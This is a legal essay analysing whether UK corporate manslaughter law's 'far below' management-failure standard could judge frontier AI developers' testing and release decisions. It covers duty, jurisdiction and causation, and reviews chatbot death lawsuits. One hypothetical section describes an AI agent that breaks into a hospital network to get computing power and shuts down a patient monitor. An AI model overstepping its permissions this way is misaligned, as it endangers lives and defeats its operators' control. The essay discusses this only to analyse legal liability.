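# Management failure as a negligence standard for frontier AI developers

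## The offence, the test and the release decision

Under United Kingdom law, an organisation commits corporate manslaughter when the way it runs its activities causes someone's death and falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Parliament created the offence in the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which came into force in April 2008. In Scotland it is called corporate homicide. The offence applies to British and foreign companies, to police forces and many government departments, and to partnerships and trade unions that employ people.

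Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. After training a model, a developer must decide whether to release it outside the company, either as a service or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Some models could help a user do serious harm, so a sound decision depends on how well the company has tested the model and what precautions it has taken. Both depend largely on how the company organises its work, and the 2007 Act contains a standard for judging how organisations handle risks to life. A court or regulator might judge release decisions by the same standard.

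### Ordinary and gross negligence

Negligence belongs mainly to civil law, where one party sues another for compensation. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. Courts judge the breach objectively. A paper by prosecutors, which the Gosport Independent Panel published after investigating deaths at a Hampshire hospital, describes the standard as the conduct of a reasonable person in the defendant's position. A defendant who never noticed the risk is still at fault if a reasonable person would have seen it.

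These rules already apply to AI. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *New statement on liability for AI harms* that courts will often find duty, breach and harm easy to apply when an AI system causes loss and no contract settles who pays. The firm was summarising a legal statement on the harder issues by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance defines the offence as a death resulting from a grossly negligent, though otherwise lawful, act or omission. The leading case, *Adomako* (1994), concerned an anaesthetist who failed to notice that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose. Henderson Chambers' *R v Hawkins, Dixon, MPM North West Ltd* (2021) summarises the six elements of the offence that the Court of Appeal set out in *Broughton* (2020). The prosecution must prove that the defendant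 had a duty and negligently breached it, and that there was a serious and obvious risk of death at the time. A risk of injury is not enough, and "serious" means much more than minimal or remote. The prosecution must also prove that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, that the breach caused or significantly contributed to the death, and that it was bad enough to deserve criminal punishment.

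A civil claimant must show that their case is more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities), while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A company could therefore owe compensation for a death and still be acquitted on the same evidence.

### Why Parliament changed the law

Before 2008, the identification doctrine meant that a company could be guilty of manslaughter only if prosecutors proved the whole offence against someone senior enough to count as its "controlling mind". After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, a judicial inquiry found fault at every level of the operator's management. The manslaughter case against the company still collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the offence against any such person.

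In report No. 237, *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), the Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, counted only four prosecutions of a corporation for manslaughter in the history of English law. One had succeeded, against a one-man company. The doctrine was harder on small firms, where one director runs everything, than on large ones that spread responsibility widely. If a company had put nobody in charge of safety, prosecutors had almost no chance of finding a controlling mind to blame.

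The Law Commission considered four ways to hold a company criminally liable for a death. Vicarious liability would have made a company answer for any crime its employees committed in the course of their work, which the Commission thought unfair to a company that had tried hard to prevent the accident. Aggregation would have combined the conduct of several controlling officers, none of them guilty alone, but it still required an inquiry into what each officer did and knew. A more radical scheme would have judged a company by how it responded after the accident, which the Commission considered too large a change to make for one crime. It chose to adapt an offence it was proposing for individuals, killing by gross carelessness, and to look for fault in the company's own way of working.

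The Commission called that fault "management failure", meaning a fault in how an organisation runs or organises an activity, as distinct from one person's mistake. It took the idea from the employer's long-standing duty to provide a safe system of work. In its example, a company's lorry driver kills someone by driving dangerously. The driving alone is not a management failure, but the company might be guilty if the driver was exhausted because the company required excessive hours, or because she worked long hours for the overtime and the company had no adequate system for noticing.

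The Commission also dropped the requirement that the risk be obvious. It reasoned that a company has no mind with which to appreciate a danger, and that it makes no sense to ask what would have been obvious to a reasonable person in a company's position. Juries could still consider whether the risk should have been obvious to the people responsible for safety. The change would matter in an AI case, where a developer might well argue that nobody foresaw the particular danger. That argument could help to show that the company behaved reasonably, but it would not defeat the charge by itself.

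The draft Bill attached to the report made a company guilty if a management failure was a cause of death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected. The Law Gazette called this definition "deceptively simple" and said the Bill described management failure in broad and vague terms. Eleven years later, Parliament kept the "far below" test but narrowed the offence. The Commission would have protected anyone affected by the company's activities, but the 2007 Act protects only people to whom the organisation owed a duty of care in negligence. The Act also requires a substantial part of the fault to lie with senior management.

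### The elements of the offence

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Manslaughter* guidance lists what the prosecution must prove:

1. The defendant is an organisation of a kind that the Act covers.
2. It owed the dead person a relevant duty of care, meaning one of the duties in the law of negligence that section 2 lists. An employer's duty to its workers is one, and a supplier's duty in connection with its goods or services is another.
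3. It committed a gross breach of that duty. Under section 1(4)(b) a breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances".
4. The way senior management, broadly the people with significant roles in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, managed or organised its activities was a substantial element in the breach.
5. The gross breach caused the death. It need not be the only cause or the main one, but it must have contributed more than minimally.

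The judge decides whether a duty existed, and the jury decides the rest. Jurors add up the failings of different people and ask whether the organisation's conduct as a whole was gross, so the senior managers' failings need not have been gross on their own. This goes further than the aggregation that the Law Commission rejected, because it doesn't require combining the failings into a single guilty individual.

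The third element contains the standard that a court or regulator might apply to AI. Parliament did not define what an organisation can reasonably be expected to do, but under section 8 the jury must consider any breach of health and safety law and may weigh official guidance and the organisation's culture. The Law Commission expected jurors to balance the likelihood and extent of the harm against the social usefulness of the activity and the cost of making it safer. Jurors might also compare the company with others in its industry. Common practice would be relevant but not conclusive, since a whole industry can fall far below what is reasonable, so a developer could not clear itself merely by showing that its rivals tested their models no better. According to the government's Explanatory Notes to the 2007 Act, an organisation is not liable if it had reasonable safeguards and a death happened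 anyway.

Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, by contrast, an employer must protect workers and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable", which means taking precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that offences under the Act do not require an injury, and that part of the burden of proof shifts to the employer.

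| Claim or offence | Who answers for it | What makes the conduct wrongful | Harm needed | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A person or an organisation | Less care than a reasonable person would take | Yes | Claimant, on the balance of probabilities |
| Gross negligence manslaughter | An individual | An exceptionally bad breach, with a serious and obvious risk of death | Death | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt |
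| Corporate manslaughter | An organisation | Conduct far below what can reasonably be expected | Death | Prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Health and safety offence by an employer | An employer | Exposing people to a risk | None | Prosecution proves the risk beyond reasonable doubt; employer proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not practicably have done more |

Individuals cannot commit corporate manslaughter, even as accomplices. A director whose own conduct was bad enough may face a charge of gross negligence manslaughter instead. The court fines a convicted organisation and may also order it to correct the failure and publicise its conviction. In England and Wales, a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the Crown Prosecution Service, so a bereaved family cannot bring the case by itself.

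Since 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, prosecutors have also had a wider rule on corporate crime, in section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. If a senior manager commits any offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority, the company now commits it too. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures in place. Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) argues that prosecutors could use this rule to convict a company through a manager's gross negligence manslaughter, without proving that its management arrangements were grossly deficient. However, section 20 of the 2007 Act abolished gross negligence manslaughter for corporations, and according to its Explanatory Notes, later prosecutions were to proceed under the 2007 Act. A court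 would have to decide whether the 2026 Act has changed that. Even if it has, a conviction under this rule would depend on one guilty manager and an obvious risk of death, so it would not test how the company as a whole was organised.

### From a trained model to a released one

A developer cannot tell from a model's design everything it can do, so it has to test the model's abilities. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network. Testers may ask the model expert questions, give it tasks in a simulated network, or compare how people perform with and without its help. Developers sometimes also use outside testers.

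The developer then adds safeguards to reduce the chance of the model causing harm. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that detects and blocks misuse, or limit who has access. Staff or contractors usually try to defeat these safeguards before release.

Most frontier developers organise this work under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Anthropic published an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. A typical framework sets thresholds for stronger safeguards. For example, the company may commit to adding them before release if a model can give real help with a biological weapon. The company writes the framework itself and can amend it. Senior executives, often advised by a safety team or committee, decide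 whether the test results justify release.

A developer that releases a model through a service can still monitor its use, tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. It can do none of this reliably once it has published the weights, because anyone may keep a copy. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company before or without release. Employees may rely on a new model for programming and research well before any customer sees it, and some of its risks begin with that use.

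Each of these stages could count as part of "the way in which its activities are managed or organised". The Crown Prosecution Service reads those words to include the overall management of safety, the training and supervision of staff, and systems of working. A safety framework and a sign-off procedure fit most easily, since both are decisions about how the company will work. For evaluations and monitoring, the answer depends largely on whether the fault lay with an individual or with how the company organised the work. An engineer who spoils one test by mistyping a setting resembles the careless lorry driver, while a company that allows three days for testing that needs three weeks is closer to the employer that exhausted her. Similarly, a company that gave nobody the job of reading warnings about misuse is closer to a management failure than one whose analyst missed a single warning.

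The Law Commission illustrated the distinction with older cases on employers' liability, some of which apply well to AI developers. In *Speed v Thomas Swift* (1943), dock employers loaded a ship by the normal method although features of that ship made the work more dangerous, and the court found their system unsafe. A developer might make the same error by running its usual tests on a model with unusual abilities. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a tug captain did not wait for the signal that was meant to protect his deckhand. The House of Lords held that a safety system nobody was operating "was therefore not being 'provided' at all". That reasoning could count against a company whose staff bypassed its safety framework to meet a launch date. In *Winter v Cardiff Rural District Council* (1950), by contrast, the employer was not liable, because loading a lorry was a routine matter that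 it could leave to the chargehand. Many choices in building and testing a model are similarly routine. The Commission stressed that such cases would be illustrations only, because whether a management failure occurred is a question of fact for the jury.

To prove a management failure, the prosecution would have to find fault in how the company trained, tested, released or monitored the model. A dangerous answer from the model would not be enough in itself, just as the lorry driver's crash is not. This would be so even though the comparison is imperfect, since a haulage company does not make its drivers.

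### Existing law and a borrowed standard

To convict a frontier developer of the offence under existing law, a prosecutor would need a death, a relevant duty owed to the person who died, and proof beyond reasonable doubt that the company's gross breach of that duty contributed to the death. If any of these is missing, the prosecution fails, however badly the company handled the release.

Whether a legislature or regulator could borrow the standard is a question of policy. A new rule could keep the comparison between what a company did and what could reasonably be expected of it, and change almost everything else. It might not require a death, or it might let a regulator delay a release, whereas a criminal court could only impose a fine afterwards. Obstacles to a manslaughter prosecution therefore do not always prevent the standard from being borrowed. The exception is any difficulty in saying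 what a reasonable developer would have done, which a regulator would face as much as a jury.

Parliament has already borrowed the 2007 Act's definition of a senior manager for another law, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Bill* factsheet (2025). That definition now helps to decide when a company is guilty of crimes that do not involve a death.

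## Duty of care, jurisdiction and cause of death

A jury would consider how badly a developer behaved only if the prosecution could show that the company owed the dead person a duty of care, that the fatal harm happened in a place the 2007 Act covers, and that the breach contributed to the death. These points are often obvious in a factory accident, but any of them could end a case involving a general-purpose AI model.

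### The duties in section 2

Section 2 creates no new duties, so a prosecutor must show that the developer owed the dead person a duty of care in negligence and that the duty falls into one of the categories the section lists.

Prosecutors should have little trouble fitting a developer's activities under one of the headings of duty in the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*. A chatbot is most naturally a service, and the Act covers duties connected with supplying goods or services "whether for consideration or not", so it would not matter that the chatbot was free. Published weights are harder to classify, because Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that software alone probably does not count as "goods" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. If a criminal court took the same view of the 2007 Act, the prosecution could use the heading for any other activity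 carried on commercially, for which the Act's Explanatory Notes give farming and mining as examples. That heading would also suit internal deployment. A company that runs an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) for its own research supplies nothing to anyone, but the research is part of its business. If the agent harmed an employee, the employer's duty would apply.

It is harder to decide whether a duty exists in negligence. The judge decides this because, according to the Explanatory Notes, the tests are heavily legal. The judge also makes any necessary findings of fact, such as whether the dead person was an employee. In gross negligence manslaughter, by contrast, the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty. A judge's ruling could therefore stop a case against a developer before jurors had considered its safety record. But the judge, unlike a jury, would give reasons,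 and an appeal on the point could settle the law for other developers.

Where the duty is not obvious, the Crown Prosecution Service refers prosecutors to *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Under *Caparo*, the harm must have been foreseeable, the parties must have had a close enough relationship, and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable. Duties under health and safety legislation, such as an employer's duty to protect the public, cannot substitute for a duty of care in negligence.

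The Act also removes some arguments that might help a developer in a civil case. The judge must ignore any rule that a person who accepted a risk is owed no duty, so a company could not rely on terms of use in which the customer accepted the risk. It is also no defence that the dead person was knowingly committing a crime.

### The Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

Few disputes about harm from AI have reached the English courts. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement predicting how judges would decide such disputes. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce, and six barristers drafted the statement, according to LawtechUK. The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026).

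The statement concerns civil liability for unintended harm. Wiggin's *AI and legal liability consultation launched on draft legal statement* notes that the draft left out criminal law. The statement is still a useful guide to whether a developer owes a duty, because section 2 takes its duties from civil negligence, but it is less useful on causation, where criminal courts have their own rules.

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains how the Taskforce expects the duty to weaken further up the supply chain. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read a scan owes the patient a duty, just as one who reads it unaided does. The tool's maker may also owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. A foundation model developer, which trains the general-purpose model underneath such tools, is unlikely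 to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A general-purpose model has so many uses that it may be hard to show the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

This protects frontier developers less than it may seem. OpenAI trains general-purpose models, but it also designs and runs ChatGPT, so it is the application developer for that product too. Safety frameworks also make some uses hard to call unforeseeable, because a company that has tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen has plainly considered that use. The protection is strongest when another business builds something the developer never knew about, such as a drug-dose calculator.

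The Taskforce also thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks. It cites *Tulip Trading* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers of open-source software owed duties to cryptocurrency owners, partly because they actively corrected the code. A&O Shearman thinks the risk of harming someone, and of breaching a duty that existed anyway, would outweigh any incentive this might give companies to leave problems unfixed. Frontier developers that run their own services often adjust safeguards, which would strengthen the argument that they owe their users a duty.

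A prosecutor would have more trouble establishing that a developer owed a duty to a stranger, such as the victim of a poisoner who had consulted its chatbot, than to a user who died after following the chatbot's advice. The Taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer could owe a duty to strangers because it had created a source of danger, for example by building a model without suitable safeguards when it knew people could misuse it to cause harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and rarer still for general-purpose systems, and it compares the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, since misuse of a model could do far wider and more serious harm. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty after selling a ship that was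 likely to be broken up in dangerous conditions in Bangladesh. But the firm accepts that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indefinite class of people.

### Where the harm must happen

Under section 28 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a court has jurisdiction over a company, British or foreign, only if the person suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom or its territorial sea, on a British ship, aircraft or hovercraft, or in certain offshore areas. The company may have committed the breach anywhere. According to the Act's Explanatory Notes, the death may also occur elsewhere, so the offence would cover someone who was poisoned in Leeds and died in a Spanish hospital.

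If a company trains and tests a model in California and a user in Leeds dies after following the model's advice, a British court could try the company even though it made every relevant decision in the United States. If the user in Leeds had instead used the model to kill someone in Lyon, the court would have no jurisdiction. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of a holiday company whose failings at its British offices cause a customer's death abroad, which the Act does not cover. A London laboratory whose carelessness killed people only in France could not be guilty for the same reason. After a worldwide disaster, prosecutors could base a charge only on deaths where the fatal harm occurred within the area set by section 28.

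Many foreign developers have British subsidiaries, which would be easier to bring to court than their parents. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to find out how a group divides its responsibilities. More than one company may be guilty, but only if gross failings within each separately contributed to the death. A subsidiary that only sold subscriptions would probably have had no part in the release decision. One that ran the safety tests, or chose the safeguards for British users, might have failings of its own. The sentencing range for fines is £180,000 to £20 million. A court normally considers only the resources of the company it has convicted, so a small subsidiary's fine might be tiny relative to its parent's resources.

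A court could convict the foreign parent but struggle to collect the fine. The Act provides no way to collect it abroad, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' criminal penalties. Britain also could not seek to extradite an executive for corporate manslaughter, since individuals cannot commit that offence. In practice, collecting the fine would depend on the parent's British assets or its willingness to pay. A developer with many British customers would have good reason to comply, but one that had only published model weights from abroad might have none.

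### Proving what would have happened

A developer could not escape liability just because a user, another company or a hospital also contributed to the death. But if an organisation is accused of failing to act, the Crown Prosecution Service says the prosecution must prove that the person would otherwise have survived, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances.

Releasing a model is an act, but most accusations against a developer would allege a missing precaution, such as a test that the company skipped or an account that it did not block. If the company skipped a capability evaluation, the prosecution would have to show that the evaluation would have revealed the danger, that a proper response would have changed the release, and that the change would have saved the person who died. If the failings lasted for months, prosecutors would also have to identify when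 action would still have prevented the death.

The Taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different safeguards to test causation. If the developer had saved the model and the fatal conversation, experts could rerun the conversation with the missing safeguard in place. Investigators cannot repeat a ferry disaster in this way. However, a model may answer differently each time. If the safeguard blocked the dangerous reply in nine runs out of ten, a civil court might well be satisfied, but a criminal jury might still have a reasonable doubt. The experiment also would not show what the person would have done after a safer reply.

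Civil courts can sometimes relax the test for causation. In *Fairchild* (2002), an industrial disease case, scientific evidence could not establish whose breach had caused the illness, and the House of Lords accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce raises the possibility of a similar approach to AI, but the Crown Prosecution Service says these exceptional rules do not apply to corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that the breach had contributed to a particular person's death, and statistics showing that a model's release had raised the national death rate would not be enough on their own.

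Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes another civil rule that the Taskforce would apply to AI. Where several breaches combine to cause one harm, and none was necessary or sufficient alone, a material contribution from the defendant's breach may be enough to establish causation. This resembles the criminal requirement of a more than minimal contribution, but a prosecutor who relied on a missing safeguard would still have to prove that the safeguard would have made a difference.

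### A user's suicide

Even if the death would not have happened without the breach, the law may treat another person's decision as the cause, which breaks the chain of causation. In the leading case, *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords said that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug (quoted in a later judgment published by the National Archives).

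The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (2026) states the current rule that the victim's act breaks the chain of causation only if it was free, deliberate and informed. An act can still be free if someone encouraged it. In a passage from *Kennedy* reproduced by the legal blog NZ Criminal Law (2007), the Lords quoted the academic Glanville Williams, who argued that persuasion may make an act much more likely without causing it the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. On that reasoning, a developer could argue that an adult who killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them had made their own decision.

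The argument would be weaker if the user was a child or too ill to choose freely, because *Kennedy* covers only responsible adults. It would also be weaker if the chatbot had misled the user. In *Field*, the prosecution argued that a man's decision to drink whisky was not informed because he did not know a crucial fact about the person he was with. The National Archives' *Benjamin Luke Field v R* records that the defence drew a new argument about causation from the law on sexual consent obtained by deception. It would be easier to argue that a user was uninformed if they took a dangerous dose because a chatbot had called it safe than if they understood that the dose would be fatal.

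A decision to die may also be a response to what the defendant did. In *Wallace, R v* (National Archives), a woman threw acid over a man, leaving him paralysed and in constant pain, and he later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge ruled that his choice and the doctors' actions had broken the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and left the question to a jury, which acquitted her of murder and manslaughter. A prosecutor might cite the case if a chatbot had contributed to a user's despair, although an acid attack is a much clearer cause of suffering than a series of conversations.

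Some organisations, such as prisons and psychiatric hospitals, have a duty to protect people from themselves, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance expressly covers failures to protect someone from self-harm. Section 2 has no separate category for chatbot users, so the prosecution would have to persuade the judge that the duty arose from supplying the service. *R v Evans* (2009) might support that argument. A woman supplied heroin to her half-sister, saw signs of an overdose and did not call for help. The Court of Appeal upheld her manslaughter conviction because she had contributed to a danger that she knew, or should have known, had become life-threatening. By analogy, the case against a developer would probably be strongest if its own monitoring had identified a user as suicidal and it had no working system for responding.

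### A criminal who misuses a model

A criminal who uses a model to plan a killing usually knows what they are doing. *Kennedy* also quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if the second exploits a situation the first created and the two are not acting together. The House of Lords had already approved this statement in *Latif* (1996). It applies almost exactly to a poisoner who gets instructions from a chatbot.

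Civil law may be more flexible. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have done so. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances must be for the developer to be liable.

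A prosecutor could ask a criminal court to recognise similar exceptions. Developers train models to refuse requests for poisons in order to stop poisoners, so it seems odd if a poisoner's decision excuses a company that left the training out. Hart and Honoré's word "normally" leaves some room for this argument. But to accept it, judges would have to limit a principle that the House of Lords called fundamental, and do so in a homicide case. A developer could add that the killer would have found the same instructions elsewhere. The prosecution would then have to show that the death would at least not have happened when or as it did.

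Under current law, some of the deaths that safety frameworks aim to prevent would therefore be among the hardest to prosecute. But the law would not protect a developer in every case involving another person. Someone who ran a program written by a model, without knowing it would disable medical equipment, would not have made an informed choice to cause the harm.

### An agent that disrupts a hospital

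Suppose an agent is working on an ordinary programming task when it breaks into a hospital's network to get more computing power. It shuts down a monitoring system, and a patient dies. Nobody told the agent to attack the hospital or knew that it was doing so.

The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable in civil law for harm that an AI caused by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on what the system could do, how independently it worked, and how closely people supervised it or should have supervised it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) observes that autonomous acts are closer in substance to human decisions, which raises the question of whether an agent could itself break the chain of causation. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, warned in its response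 to the Taskforce's draft that if a system's learning counted as a new intervening act, injured people could face a "justice gap" with nobody liable.

A criminal court would probably reject the idea. *Kennedy* rests on respect for people's choices, and an AI system is not a legal person that could bear responsibility instead. The idea would also perversely give a company more protection the less it supervised its agents.

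The parties would probably argue instead over what counts as an act of the same kind. If the developer's tests had shown agents exceeding their permissions to finish a task, the prosecution would say that the attack was another example. The defence would describe the event more narrowly, as an unprovoked attack on a hospital's monitors, which nobody had seen before. As the Law Commission proposed, the prosecution need not prove an obvious risk of death. But the judge would still consider foreseeability in deciding whether the company owed the patient a duty. Although the patient was a stranger to the developer, a duty would be easier to justify because the danger came from the company's own technology and not from an independent criminal.

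Because the patient was already ill, the prosecution would also need medical evidence that the patient would have lived longer if the monitor had been working. The hospital's lack of a backup might be another cause, and a customer who gave the agent excessive access might also be at fault. Prosecutors would have to examine each organisation's duty and breach separately, and more than one organisation could be guilty.

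### When the developer has published the weights

Publishing a model's weights makes the prosecution's case harder to prove, although the legal test of causation stays the same. The developer can no longer see what users ask or withdraw the model, so the Taskforce's exception for a developer with the power to prevent misuse would rarely apply after release. The prosecution would have to focus on the decision to publish and argue that the model was obviously dangerous by then.

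If someone deliberately removed the model's safeguards and another person used the modified model to commit murder, the developer could argue that two free decisions broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the death. The prosecution would reply that the developer should have expected the removal, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. That might show that publishing the weights was unreasonable, but under *Kennedy* a free decision can break the chain even if it was foreseeable.

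A user who dies after following false medical advice did not make an informed decision, regardless of whether the model ran on the developer's servers or on the user's own computer. An agent's unprompted attack would not involve a free human choice to cause harm either. In both cases, though, the developer might have no record of what happened, and investigators would need to find out which version of the model was running and who had modified it. A developer that published a model's weights and then issued no updates would also be harder to compare with the programmers in *Tulip Trading*.

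### Lawsuits against chatbot companies

Most of the reported litigation over deaths is American and civil. One of the most important rulings so far came in *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence and wrongful death. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, before trial.

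Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026, alleging negligence over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other people's mental health. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that a Canadian mother sued the company in June over her daughter's suicide. In England, the ages and circumstances of the people involved in such cases would matter, because a court applying *Kennedy* would ask whether each person was capable of a free and informed decision.

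Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim that avoids much of this difficulty. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. If she believed the schedule was safe, she did not knowingly choose to risk death. An English prosecutor would still have to prove that, without the chatbot's advice, she would have kept taking the medicine.

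Other cases concern people whom ChatGPT users allegedly killed. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI separately in June 2026 after two shootings in which the alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged them to seek real-world support and it had cooperated with law enforcement in both cases.

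Several states have also subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into its users' safety. None of these actions is a criminal prosecution of the company. A ruling for the claimants would not bind an English judge, and a civil finding that ChatGPT had contributed to a death would not meet the criminal standard of proof. The lawsuits could still produce evidence that a British prosecutor would need, such as records of what OpenAI's monitoring detected and what its staff did in response.

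## How courts have applied "far below" since 2008

Once the prosecution has established a duty of care, jurors must decide whether the organisation's conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected of it. They get some guidance from the 2007 Act and more from the judge and expert witnesses. About 40 prosecutions also show what "far below" means in practice, although most concerned deaths in places like factories, building sites and waste plants.

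### The section 8 factors

Under section 8 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, jurors must first consider whether the organisation broke any health and safety legislation that relates to the alleged breach. If it did, they must consider how serious that failure was and how much of a risk of death it posed. Filing inspection reports late and removing the guard from a shredder may both break the law, but removing the guard is much more likely to kill someone.

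The remaining factors are optional. Jurors may consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that probably encouraged the failure or led people to tolerate it. They may take account of health and safety guidance, which the Act defines as a code, manual or similar publication from an authority that enforces health and safety legislation. They may also consider anything else they think relevant.

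These definitions suit a factory better than a frontier developer. The factor about attitudes and practices refers back to a breach of health and safety legislation, so it does not apply if the company broke no such law. An employer's general duty under the 1974 Act to protect the public might apply, but a court would have to decide whether that duty covers people harmed by an AI model. The definition of guidance excludes a developer's own safety framework and any code written by an industry group. Jurors could still consider these documents as other relevant matters, but section 8 would not require them to.

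The Crown Prosecution Service says other evidence may be relevant, including an earlier near miss, cost cutting and a failure to follow the organisation's own written procedures. Even failings unrelated to the death may count if they show a poor attitude to safety. A prosecutor could therefore tell jurors that a developer had skipped a step in its safety framework, even though the company wrote the framework voluntarily.

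### What judges tell juries

According to the Crown Prosecution Service, judges often add to the statutory definition by borrowing phrases from gross negligence manslaughter, especially from *Adomako*, in which an anaesthetist missed a loose oxygen tube. They may tell jurors that the conduct must be "truly, exceptionally bad", or "so bad that it amounts to a crime and deserving of punishment". The judge must make jurors understand how high the threshold is.

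Some judges in corporate manslaughter trials have used a direction from *Misra* (2004), according to the law firm Hickman & Rose. In that case, two junior doctors failed to treat a patient's infection after a knee operation. Judges who use the direction tell jurors that even very serious mistakes and errors of judgement are "nowhere near enough" for manslaughter. The conduct must also have shown indifference to "an obviously serious risk to the life" of the person who died.

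The *Misra* direction is an awkward fit for the corporate offence. It compares the defendant with a reasonably competent junior doctor, so a judge has to adapt it for an organisation. It also refers to an obvious risk, which the prosecution does not have to prove against a company. If a model caused a death in a way nobody had expected, the developer would probably ask for this direction, because jurors might think they could convict only if the danger had been obvious. The prosecution would ask the judge to keep to the words of the Act.

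Critics have long objected that the *Adomako* test is circular, because it tells jurors to convict if they think the conduct was bad enough to be a crime. Two juries could reach different verdicts on the same facts, and a company cannot know beforehand whether its conduct would be criminal. Bennett and Alghrani, in *Patient Safety and Organisational Accountability* (2026), quote another legal scholar who called the law of gross negligence manslaughter "something of a dog's breakfast".

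The courts have answered this objection twice. In *Adomako*, Lord Mackay accepted that the test was circular to some extent, but said that how far conduct must depart from proper standards is a matter of degree, and that a closer definition would be only spuriously precise. In *Misra*, the doctors argued that the offence was too uncertain to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal replied that jurors decide whether the negligence was gross, which is a question of fact and not of law, and that if it was gross, the law makes it criminal.

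These answers support the test's legality but do not make its results easier to predict. The Act's own definition is less circular because it requires jurors to compare the organisation's conduct with what could reasonably be expected and does not mention crime or punishment. A regulator that borrowed the standard could leave out the language of *Adomako*.

### Expert witnesses

Jurors who have never worked on a roof or trained an AI model may need an expert to explain what a careful organisation would have done. *Sellu*, in which the Court of Appeal quashed a surgeon's manslaughter conviction, limits what the expert can say. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, an expert may explain what the standard of care required and how far the defendant fell short of it, using examples or yardsticks to help jurors judge this. The expert may not simply assert that the failings were gross, because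 that is for the jury to decide.

Prosecutors may need one expert on the activity that caused the death and another on how organisations should manage safety and supervise their staff. In an AI case, the first might specialise in testing models for a particular danger, and the second might come from an industry with older safety systems, such as aviation.

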